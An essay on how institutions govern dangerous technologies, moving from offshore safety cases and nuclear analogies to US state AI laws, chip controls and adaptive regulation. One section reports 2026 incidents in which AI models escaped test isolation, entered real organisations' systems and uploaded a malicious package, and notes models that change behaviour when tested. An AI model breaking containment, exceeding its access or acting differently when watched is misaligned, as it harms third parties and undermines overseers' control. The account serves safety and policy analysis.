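In July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded, pipelines from neighbouring platforms fed the fire, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that the inspection had been too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

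In his 1990 report, Cullen recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case for its installation. Britain already required something similar for nuclear plants and large chemical sites on land. The requirement was meant to make companies think through their own hazards instead of waiting for an inspector to find a broken rule. It became law offshore in 1992. Britain's railways and armed forces adopted safety cases too, and AI companies have begun to borrow the idea.

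In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The design flaw that allowed this had existed for decades, and the aircraft's recently completed safety case should have caught it.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found the safety case full of errors and concluded that careful work would have prevented the accident. The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the exercise as paperwork.

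Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by those who had to live with the risks. He complained that existing ones were too long, that organisations paid outsiders to write them, and that the people who operated the equipment had too little say. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start from the conclusion that the equipment was safe.

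Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who criticised Perrow's view of redundancy, objected in 2011 that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. She recommended that engineers try to show that it is unsafe instead. A regulator could correct for this bias by looking for flaws in the argument, but only if its staff know as much as the company's. No British platform has had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters were also rare before 1992, so this is weak evidence that safety cases work.

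### Copying the form without the function

A government can copy the laws and agencies of a successful country without gaining the ability to achieve the same results. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments fail to carry out their own policies, call this "isomorphic mimicry". Similarly, predators leave the harmless scarlet kingsnake alone because its coloured bands look much like those of the venomous coral snake.

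Governments most easily adopt rules without applying them when outsiders reward the appearance of reform. An aid donor can check whether a country has passed an anti-corruption law, but has much more trouble checking whether officials still take bribes. Uganda once scored 99 out of 100 for its anti-corruption laws in an international assessment, but far lower for applying them. Nobody has to intend deception, because officials may sincerely believe that adopting best practice is the same as improving.

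Ostrom's principles are just as easy to copy in this way. Cox and colleagues describe three Indian communities that all had graduated penalties for misusing their forest. Only the one that strictly applied the penalties managed its forest successfully. A village assembly in Tanzania included every resident but made few effective decisions about the shared pasture. The Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala has clear boundaries on many maps, but nearly 80 per cent of farmers surveyed in one community on its edge knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries.

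The incentive is simple to calculate. Suppose a safety certificate is worth 20 to a company, the paperwork costs 2, and actually changing how people work costs 12, including the paperwork. If the certifier looks only at the paperwork, a company that copies the form gains 18, while one that does the real work gains 8. If the certifier has a probability p of recognising a hollow copy and refusing the certificate, copying the form is worth

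20 × (1 − p) − 2

which is more than 8 whenever p is below one half. A company would do the real work even with a careless certifier if safer operations were worth at least 10 to the company itself. Villagers who depend on a fishery are often in that position, which may be why monitors who answer to the users did so well in the comparison of cases. A company whose accidents would mostly harm strangers usually isn't.

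Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend judging an institution by whether it solves a problem that local people recognise, rather than by how closely it resembles a model. People can directly test whether some controls on dangerous technology work. The MIT group, for example, sent disguised orders to DNA suppliers to find out whether screening would stop the orders. Inspectors of nuclear material can ask an operator to open a can and weigh the contents. But a safety case for a new kind of reactor includes claims about accidents that have never happened, and a regulator cannot test those claims by causing a meltdown.

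## Which parts of AI governance are borrowed, and which depend on how AI works?

AI regulators, like regulators of a new kind of reactor, most want to prevent accidents that have never happened, so people look for lessons in the history of other technologies. Those who worry about catastrophes usually turn to nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, surveys these attempts in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation". She found 43 that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engaged with a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations.

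These criteria favour the analogy because they mostly exclude people who think it is worthless. Such people are unlikely to study a nuclear case closely and then base recommendations on it. The review is a good guide to how people use nuclear history, but it can't show how often the resulting advice is right.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Works on the early history of nuclear technology cover the first attempts to control it. Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers cannot put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind them. This lesson carries over well to AI because it depends mostly on how badly large organisations keep secrets, and little on the details of nuclear technology.

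Works on international security borrow Cold War concepts. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because retaliation would destroy both. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. The logic is general, but deterrence works only if the rivals can find the project in time and do enough damage, which depends on how large, visible and well protected the computers are.

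Works on international institutions mostly discuss whether AI needs its own version of the IAEA. The remaining works deal with safety rules inside one country, and they draw on nuclear power more than on weapons. Some recommend requiring developers to show that risks stay below preset limits, or to decide beforehand which events they will report. Another suggests copying nuclear liability law, which makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents, often up to a limit, and requires insurance. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks, and its proposals are the closest to what legislators have since enacted.

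She mainly concludes that the analogy can be useful but isn't a template. It provides concepts for describing rivalry between states. It also includes cautionary examples, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, which several writers take to mean that no state will accept a deal that locks in another's lead. And it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international ownership.

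Hatz adds that it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but comparing AI with almost anything would produce a list of policies that don't fit. The comparison is more useful when the reason a policy fails suggests an alternative. In her best example, verification, inspectors struggle to check software, so several researchers have asked what physical thing inspectors could check instead.

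### An international agency for AI

In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency for projects to build superintelligence. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment once a project passed some threshold of capability or computing power.

Most of the analyses that Hatz reviews doubt that anyone could simply copy the IAEA. They give these reasons:

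- AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology.
- Software is much harder to monitor than uranium.
- AI develops faster than international bodies respond.
- Private companies lead the field, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology.
- No event has persuaded governments of the danger as Hiroshima did.
- The IAEA itself has trouble enforcing its rules.

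Only some of these objections are about how AI works. Governments could take over the leading companies, as the United States took over fission research during the Second World War, and a disaster could produce a consensus within days. But software would be just as hard to monitor, so the new agency would still have to work out what its inspectors should look at.

Other proposals try to avoid this problem. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an organisation modelled on those for aviation and shipping. It would certify that a country regulates its AI developers properly, and let that country inspect each developer. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", in which a limited number of states would have the most advanced AI, follow agreed norms on its use and share the benefits. This would need less intrusive monitoring, but the excluded states would have to accept a permanent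 disadvantage, which is already a common complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

None of these bodies exists. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) describes how ambitions shrank over a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain objected that the text did too little about governance and security, while the United States objected that it leaned too far towards regulation. China has proposed a global AI organisation of its own.

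Wallsten, an economist, thinks the standard responses to dangerous technologies all fail for AI at once. He calls AI "omni-use" because a user can switch from a beneficial purpose to a harmful one mid-conversation. He proposes an independent institute rather than a regulator. It would have about fourteen scholars and a budget of around $12 million a year, and it would develop the concepts that governance needs, as the RAND Corporation did for nuclear strategy in the 1940s and 1950s. He argues that the institute would not need access to companies' models, because it would study actors, incentives and institutions.

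This is close to first-principles design, and the RAND precedent only partly supports it. RAND helped develop the concept of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a surprise attack. The concept is general, but RAND's analysts showed why it mattered by studying how many American bombers would survive on particular airfields. A similar institute for AI would probably also need to know a good deal about what the models can do.

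### Matching AI to older technologies

RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) looked for precedents for AI by comparing four technologies on characteristics that affected how people governed them. The entries for genetic engineering describe the field at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference.

| Technology | Dangerous? | Dual-use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Physical parts that someone can control? |
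|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

US export controls on encryption are a cautionary example for AI governance. The government tried to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, but the products were mathematics and software, and programmers published free versions that anyone could copy. Constitutional protection of speech also made it doubtful that the government could legally stop Americans from publishing code. Vermeer warns policymakers against any AI control that depends heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

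He then suggests that an international regime like the nuclear one may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and use, and reliant on physical assets that someone can monitor. AI that is dangerous but accessible may suit the approach biologists took to recombinant DNA, with pauses and shared norms among researchers. AI with minimal risks can follow the loose, cooperative model of the internet.

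This rule is hard to apply because one AI system can resemble different technologies at different times. A leading model in training resembles nuclear technology, because training takes enormous resources and large buildings full of equipment. If the developer then releases the weights, the model resembles encryption. A regulator who chose the nuclear approach based on the training stage would have no control after the release. So the rule has to match tools to the stages of a system's life as well as to kinds of AI.

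Vermeer's own evidence also shows that norms among researchers can fail even when nearly everyone accepts them. Biologists respected the pause on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had genetically edited, in violation of Chinese rules and despite international warnings. Some researchers had known about his work and did not stop him.

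### Three state laws

American states have adopted measures familiar from older industries: written safety plans, incident reports and independent audits. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which another law firm, WSGR, says was largely modelled on the other two laws.

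All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

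| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main provisions take effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Computing power that makes a company a "frontier developer" | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Deadline for frontier developers to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
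| Developers that must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same, from January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |

These duties depend on two measurements, training compute and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), the text of the law, requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only developers whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

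A company can estimate how much computing power it will need to train a model before it starts. Training a large language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. With half as many parameters, it would need 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, so its developer would have none of these duties.

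Computing power is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is, and revenue barely indicates it at all. A start-up with little income could train a very dangerous model without having to publish a safety framework. The revenue test is better at identifying which companies can afford to comply. The New York legislature originally used computing power to define large developers too, but replaced it with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies, or those behind the leaders, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

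California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that took a month to confirm a suspected incident might still meet California's deadline, but it would miss New York's.

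The IAEA could base its detection goals for plutonium on how long it takes to make bomb parts. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, partly because AI incidents could vary so much. New York put the office that will run its AI law inside the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. The AI law's 72-hour deadline may have come from existing practice.

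The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* added the audits. A large developer must hire an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

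Congress may override some of this. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill from June 2026 used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same $500 million threshold, but required audits every six months. By late November, no federal statute had displaced the state laws. Legislators were rewriting the leading bill to preserve stricter state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

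The similarity between these laws makes compliance easier, but it is not evidence that the thresholds are right, because each legislature copied numbers that nobody had yet tested. If 10^26 operations is the wrong threshold, all three states will have made the same mistake.

### Rules for companies and rules for models

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further. It would have required safety protocols before training began and made developers liable for some harms. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An analysis by the California Assembly quotes his objection to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened a group of experts, who studied earlier technologies among other evidence and reported in June 2025. SB 53 puts their recommendations into law and relies mainly on transparency.

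Regulating the developer requires fewer technical details than regulating the model. Suppose a legislature wants to ban models that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. It has to define a novice, decide how much help is too much, choose a test and set a pass mark. It may have to do this again when a new kind of model appears. If it regulates the developer instead, it can require the company to write down how it will test for this danger, follow that plan, report the results truthfully and protect employees who report violations. These duties rest on the general premises of mechanism design, that companies know things the government does not and may benefit from hiding them.

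SB 53 follows this approach closely. Another California Assembly analysis explains that the law sets no standards and instead requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

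The technical details are still needed, but companies now have to supply them, as with the new reactor rules. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has a framework and follows it, so a company with a weak framework can pass. Companies can also weaken their frameworks. Wallsten describes how Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, citing competitive pressure. It removed a commitment not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards. Under SB 53, a company that did this would have to publish the change and its reasons, but could go ahead.

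The penalties are also small. The maximum fine in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose a company gains $10 million by skipping a test it had promised to run. By the inspection formula, a $1 million fine deters this only if the chance of detection is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent. With a $3 million fine, the chance must be at least 77 per cent or so. The June draft in Congress allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that ran for 100 days could bring a $100 million fine, and a detection chance of about 9 per cent would be enough. The risk to its reputation also deters a company, but less so if its rivals are skipping tests too.

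Honest disclosure may mislead the public for a reason peculiar to AI, which is that recent advanced models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A developer could publish every test result truthfully and still give the wrong idea of how the model acts in ordinary use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements, ranging from software that advises judges on sentencing to the voluntary promises of leading AI companies. The sentencing software, by contrast, is a trade secret that a statistician could assess if a court forced the company to reveal it.

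Rost rated all six cases alone, and acknowledges that the weakest institutions in the sample also oversee the most capable models, so the comparison cannot show whether the institutions or the models cause the trouble. But the ratings do not affect the basic point that measurements of uranium are the same whether or not an inspector is present.

### Counting chips

Control of computing hardware is the main governance tool designed around how AI works. It follows the logic of nuclear safeguards, with advanced chips as the closest equivalent to uranium. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and nearly all of the best ones depend on a few companies, including the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Data and algorithms have no similar bottleneck.

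Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it averages 40 per cent of that during training, a single chip would need nearly 8,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost close to $1 billion. They would also draw about 22 megawatts of power before counting the cooling, which would make the project hard to hide in an ordinary office building.

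An inspector could use sampling here, as with cans of plutonium. Suppose a country has declared 1 million of these chips and moves 32,000 of them to a hidden site. An inspector who checks 71 randomly chosen entries on the country's list has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

Better training methods would weaken this control. If they halved every year the computing needed for a given ability, an equally capable model would take only 4,000 chips after three years, and the inspector would have to check 575 entries for the same chance of success. The developer would also fall well below the threshold in the state laws. The IAEA's significant quantity does not shrink like this, because physics determines how much plutonium can sustain an explosion.

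Chips also differ from plutonium in that a state can misuse them without moving them. A chip can take part in a forbidden training run one day and serve a hospital the next without leaving its rack, so checking that it is still there would not reveal the misuse. Inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips had computed, and those records might contain commercial or military secrets. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear arms, provided governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. This forecast is plausible, but governments have not yet used the inspection technology in a treaty.

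Girish Sastry and colleagues, who make the most detailed case for governing computing power, concede that smuggled chips would be hard to find because they are not radioactive. They also point out that the release of trained weights has no real nuclear parallel. A trained model is easy to copy, and it takes far less computing power to run than it took to train, by several orders of magnitude in Wallsten's estimate. Controlling chips can therefore slow the creation of a dangerous model much more than its use.

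### How long a lead lasts

The value of controlling the leading developers depends on how soon anyone can download an equally capable model. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

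Raschka's figure comes from benchmark scores, and a model that scores well on benchmarks can be worse at other tasks. It also leaves out the stronger models that leading companies do not release. But even if the true gap is twice as long, it is short compared with the time institutions take to act. If a company released a closed model just after an Illinois audit, the next audit would be a year away. By then, open-weight models with similar abilities would probably have been available for months.

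A delay of half a year still helps if people use it well. Software companies can find and repair many security flaws in that time, especially if they can use the closed model to look for them. The delay helps much less against biological weapons, because developing new vaccines and building factories usually takes longer. A half-year lead can therefore make restricted access a reasonable control against cyberattacks but a poor one against biological weapons.

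The state laws deal with only part of this. They define deployment to include giving other people a model to copy or modify, so an American developer that releases a frontier model's weights must publish the required report. The duties fall on whoever trained the model, and a state attorney general would have trouble enforcing them against a laboratory in China. An American company that only downloads and runs the model has no duties under these laws.

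In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The Record lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs called the use of these models a security risk, warned that removing them later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

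Their recommendation is aimed at the models' users because the government can identify them but cannot recall the copies. The recommendation could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would not stop a criminal who downloads the same file. Stricter controls on American developers might even increase that dependence if they made American models more expensive or delayed their release. Open weights also have large benefits, as Wallsten stresses, because they speed up research and let poorer countries use AI that they could not afford to build.

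### The models that got out of their tests

One of the oldest rules for handling dangerous things is to keep them isolated during testing. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that they had failed to do this with their models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

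The Anthropic models were being tested on their hacking skills. Anthropic explained in September that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the company had turned off the safeguards that stop its released models from helping with cyberattacks. In one case, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

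Anthropic first used software to search 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this search missed at least one of the four known incidents, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

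On one reading, these incidents resulted from a local mistake. The testers meant to isolate the model, but somebody set up a network wrongly, so the principle of isolation was not at fault. The testers lacked a detail about one test environment, which an outside company had supplied, and no general theory would have told them which setting to check. The remedy would have been a case-by-case approach, in which people who know the equipment inspect it before each test.

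On the other reading, the principle was inadequate. The testers had three possible protections: the barrier around the network, the safeguards against hacking, and the model's tendency to avoid attacking real targets. Because they trusted the barrier, they turned off the safeguards and told the model that nothing was real. When the barrier turned out to be missing, the other two protections were already gone. This is the shared failure that Sagan found in nuclear weapons, and a designer could have predicted it without knowing anything about AI.

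Anthropic's assessment gives this second reading some further support. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Rost worries that a model will behave better in a test than in the world, whereas these models did real damage because they mistook the world for a test. In both cases, unlike with a virus in a sealed cabinet, the safety of the test depends on what the model infers about its situation.

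The OpenAI case in July is stronger evidence against relying on isolation, because the models got through an existing barrier. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has no bearing on isolation, because it was a failure of the model's judgement and involved no barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude internet access, and that the model then took unauthorised actions online.

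Both readings are partly right, because they concern different levels of the design. Testers still need to keep a dangerous model away from real systems. A network barrier, the tool they used in these incidents, fails if one setting is wrong or if the model is good enough at finding holes. They could have worked out from general reasoning that they should add a protection that did not depend on the barrier. But they needed to know about AI to choose that protection and to judge how capable a model it could contain.

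OpenAI's later changes combine borrowed measures with ones that depend on how AI works. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also adopted safety cases, and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

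Repeated testing of a barrier would be good practice for any dangerous technology, but the 35-second figure makes sense only for AI. A model that produces 100 tokens a second could write 3,500 of them in that time, enough for many short commands, and the 35 seconds begin only after someone has noticed the problem and ordered the halt. A halt also can't recall a malicious package that the model has already uploaded. In October, Anthropic took the blunter measure of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

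The public learned of the Anthropic incidents because the company chose to publish them. California's reporting law was already in force, but it defines a critical safety incident as one involving death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody died when Claude entered three organisations' systems, and Anthropic found no deception, so the 15-day reporting deadline probably never applied. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The states did not borrow the reporting of near misses, from which airlines and nuclear plants learn a great deal.

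## How can an institution be designed before the details are known?

California's legislators defined a reportable AI incident about ten months before companies disclosed test break-ins, which the definition probably doesn't cover. If the legislators had waited, they could have written a better definition. But in the meantime, companies would have had no duty to report anything, and they would have had more time to build their products and habits around not having to report.

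### Too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change, but people do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. The harm is now well known, but changing the car means changing much of what people have built around it.

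The dilemma is a problem for both sides of the dispute about first-principles design. Designers who wait for the facts about a technology may learn which control would have worked only when it is too late to use it, while those who start from general premises can act in time but have to choose controls without knowing which ones suit the technology.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the speed of entrenchment matters. Suppose a government can choose a control only once, and its chance of choosing the right one starts at 20 per cent and rises by 10 percentage points a year. As the technology becomes entrenched, the share of the harm that the right control can prevent falls from 100 per cent by 10 points a year. The best time to act is after four years, when the government has a 60 per cent chance of preventing 60 per cent of the harm, which averages out to 36 per cent of the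 harm prevented. If the technology became entrenched half as fast, the government could wait eight years, be certain of choosing correctly, and still prevent 60 per cent of the harm.

Collingridge thought that predicting the effects of a new technology was hopeless, so he concentrated on keeping it easy to change. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo easily. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still work acceptably when someone makes an error, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. For example, a country with forty small power stations of several types can close the type that turns out to be dangerous, but a country with two identical large ones may have to keep them running. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many people who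 cite the dilemma neglect the rest of his advice.

Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend without predicting the mistakes. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for pollution from cars. He answers that ignorance is rarely complete. Engineers in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the effects of cars. He recommends developing several versions of a technology while knowledge is scarce and making sure that at least some are easy to correct. This advice is more modest than Collingridge's rule and easier to follow, though it helps only a designer who has some influence over which versions get built.

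The dilemma is also worse for some technologies than for others. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, compares several decades of cases. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as a new kind of factory emitting pollutants that chemists already understood. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where the risks were hard to calculate but a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment and almost nobody opposed strict safety rules. They struggled when the cause of harm was previously unknown, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Parson also expects trouble when the risk depends on how people choose to use a technology, or when one name covers many different activities, as with AI and synthetic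 biology.

### Why treaties arrive weak and stay weak

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) applies similar reasoning to agreements between states. Governments are uncertain about what a new technology will do, so they disagree about what an agreement would be worth to them. The ability to build and use the technology is also concentrated in a few countries. Those countries expect most of the benefits and want few restrictions, while the others worry more about the risks or want a share of the technology. Early agreements are therefore mostly guidelines and declarations.

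Both obstacles shrink as knowledge and equipment spread. But lock-in also grows, because industries, ministries and professional routines form around the technology and the early guidelines. By the time governments can agree on binding rules, they tend to adopt rules that match their existing practices.

Rabitz's example of a young technology is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, and members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted decisions that mostly restate existing commitments. Governments still struggle to distinguish synthetic biology from ordinary genetic engineering. China and a handful of industrialised countries do most of the research. Poorer countries have asked for access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United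 States has resisted anything that would weaken its companies' patents or impose burdensome risk assessments.

Rabitz argues that deep, binding rules would have spread the benefits more widely and reduced the risks. That depends on what the rules said. If governments cannot yet define synthetic biology, a binding treaty might cover the wrong experiments, and by his theory it would then be hard to change. He also counts the lack of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as a gap in the governance of synthetic biology, but that gap dates from 1972, so the newness of the technology cannot explain it.

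Early rules within one country can be much stronger than early treaties. American biologists knew little about the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1976, but the National Institutes of Health could still impose containment rules on the researchers it funded. This suggests that early treaties are weak mainly because every government has to consent, and less because governments know little about the dangers.

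Nuclear safety is Rabitz's example of a mature technology. Before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments had binding agreements on liability for accidents, physical protection of nuclear material, and emergency help among the Nordic countries, but the IAEA's 1978 safety standards were not binding. Within a year, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notice of accidents and one on help for affected countries. Both covered the aftermath of accidents, not prevention, and built on existing non-binding practice. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, and a convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste in 1997. These also mostly turned existing standards into law. The 1994 convention has weak rules on reporting and compliance, and its article on closing unsafe reactors is vague.

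Rabitz thinks that without lock-in, governments would have created something better, perhaps with strong monitoring or a central international regulator. This is hard to test because there is no historical case to compare it with. In 1946 there was no nuclear power industry to protect, and governments still could not agree to give an international body authority over dangerous plants. Rabitz could attribute that failure to the obstacles that face any new technology. But on his theory those obstacles fade only as lock-in grows, so there may never be a time when governments face neither problem. A simpler explanation for the weak conventions is that governments do not want foreigners to be able to close their power stations, however old the industry is.

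The loss from these weak conventions may also be smaller than Rabitz suggests. Parson calls the safety record of civilian nuclear power a remarkable success. By his figures, radiation from Three Mile Island and Fukushima will cause almost no deaths among the public, although the evacuation at Fukushima killed about fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. Nuclear power has therefore been safer than coal, but better treaties might still have made it safer. Parson also warns that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

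Chemical weapons are an exception to the pattern. A 1925 protocol banned their use in war, and nearly seventy years later governments substantially changed the rules by agreeing to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors. The technology was old, but few armed forces still relied on it. A designer should therefore consider how much depends on a technology, and not only its age, when judging whether governments can still change the rules.

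### Rules made for revision

If early rules are often wrong and later ones tend to copy them, legislators need to make the early ones easy to change. A common proposal is to fix an institution's functions and procedures in advance and leave its tools and parameters open. For example, a law might require laboratories to report accidents to an independent body, and let that body decide which accidents count and how soon laboratories must report them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends updating rules in this way by default for new technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing.

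Legislators have several ways to build revision into a rule. They differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | What prompts a change | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | The calendar | The rule stays |
| Expiry clause | The calendar | The rule lapses |
| Delegated power | An agency's judgement | The rule stays |
| Evidence trigger | A finding named in advance | The new duty does not begin, unless the law sets a final date |
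| Experimentalist governance | A comparison of results | Each local unit keeps its own method |

A review date makes officials reconsider a rule, but they can leave it unchanged. An expiry clause puts more pressure on the rule's supporters, who have to win the argument again to keep it. An expiry clause suits a bargain whose value is uncertain, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. It is riskier for a safety rule, because an opponent who can delay the vote can end the rule without having to defend that result.

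Delegated power lets an agency change details without new legislation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change that number. Parson wants more delegation of this kind, including some power to decide which technologies a rule covers. He accepts that this would move authority from elected politicians to experts.

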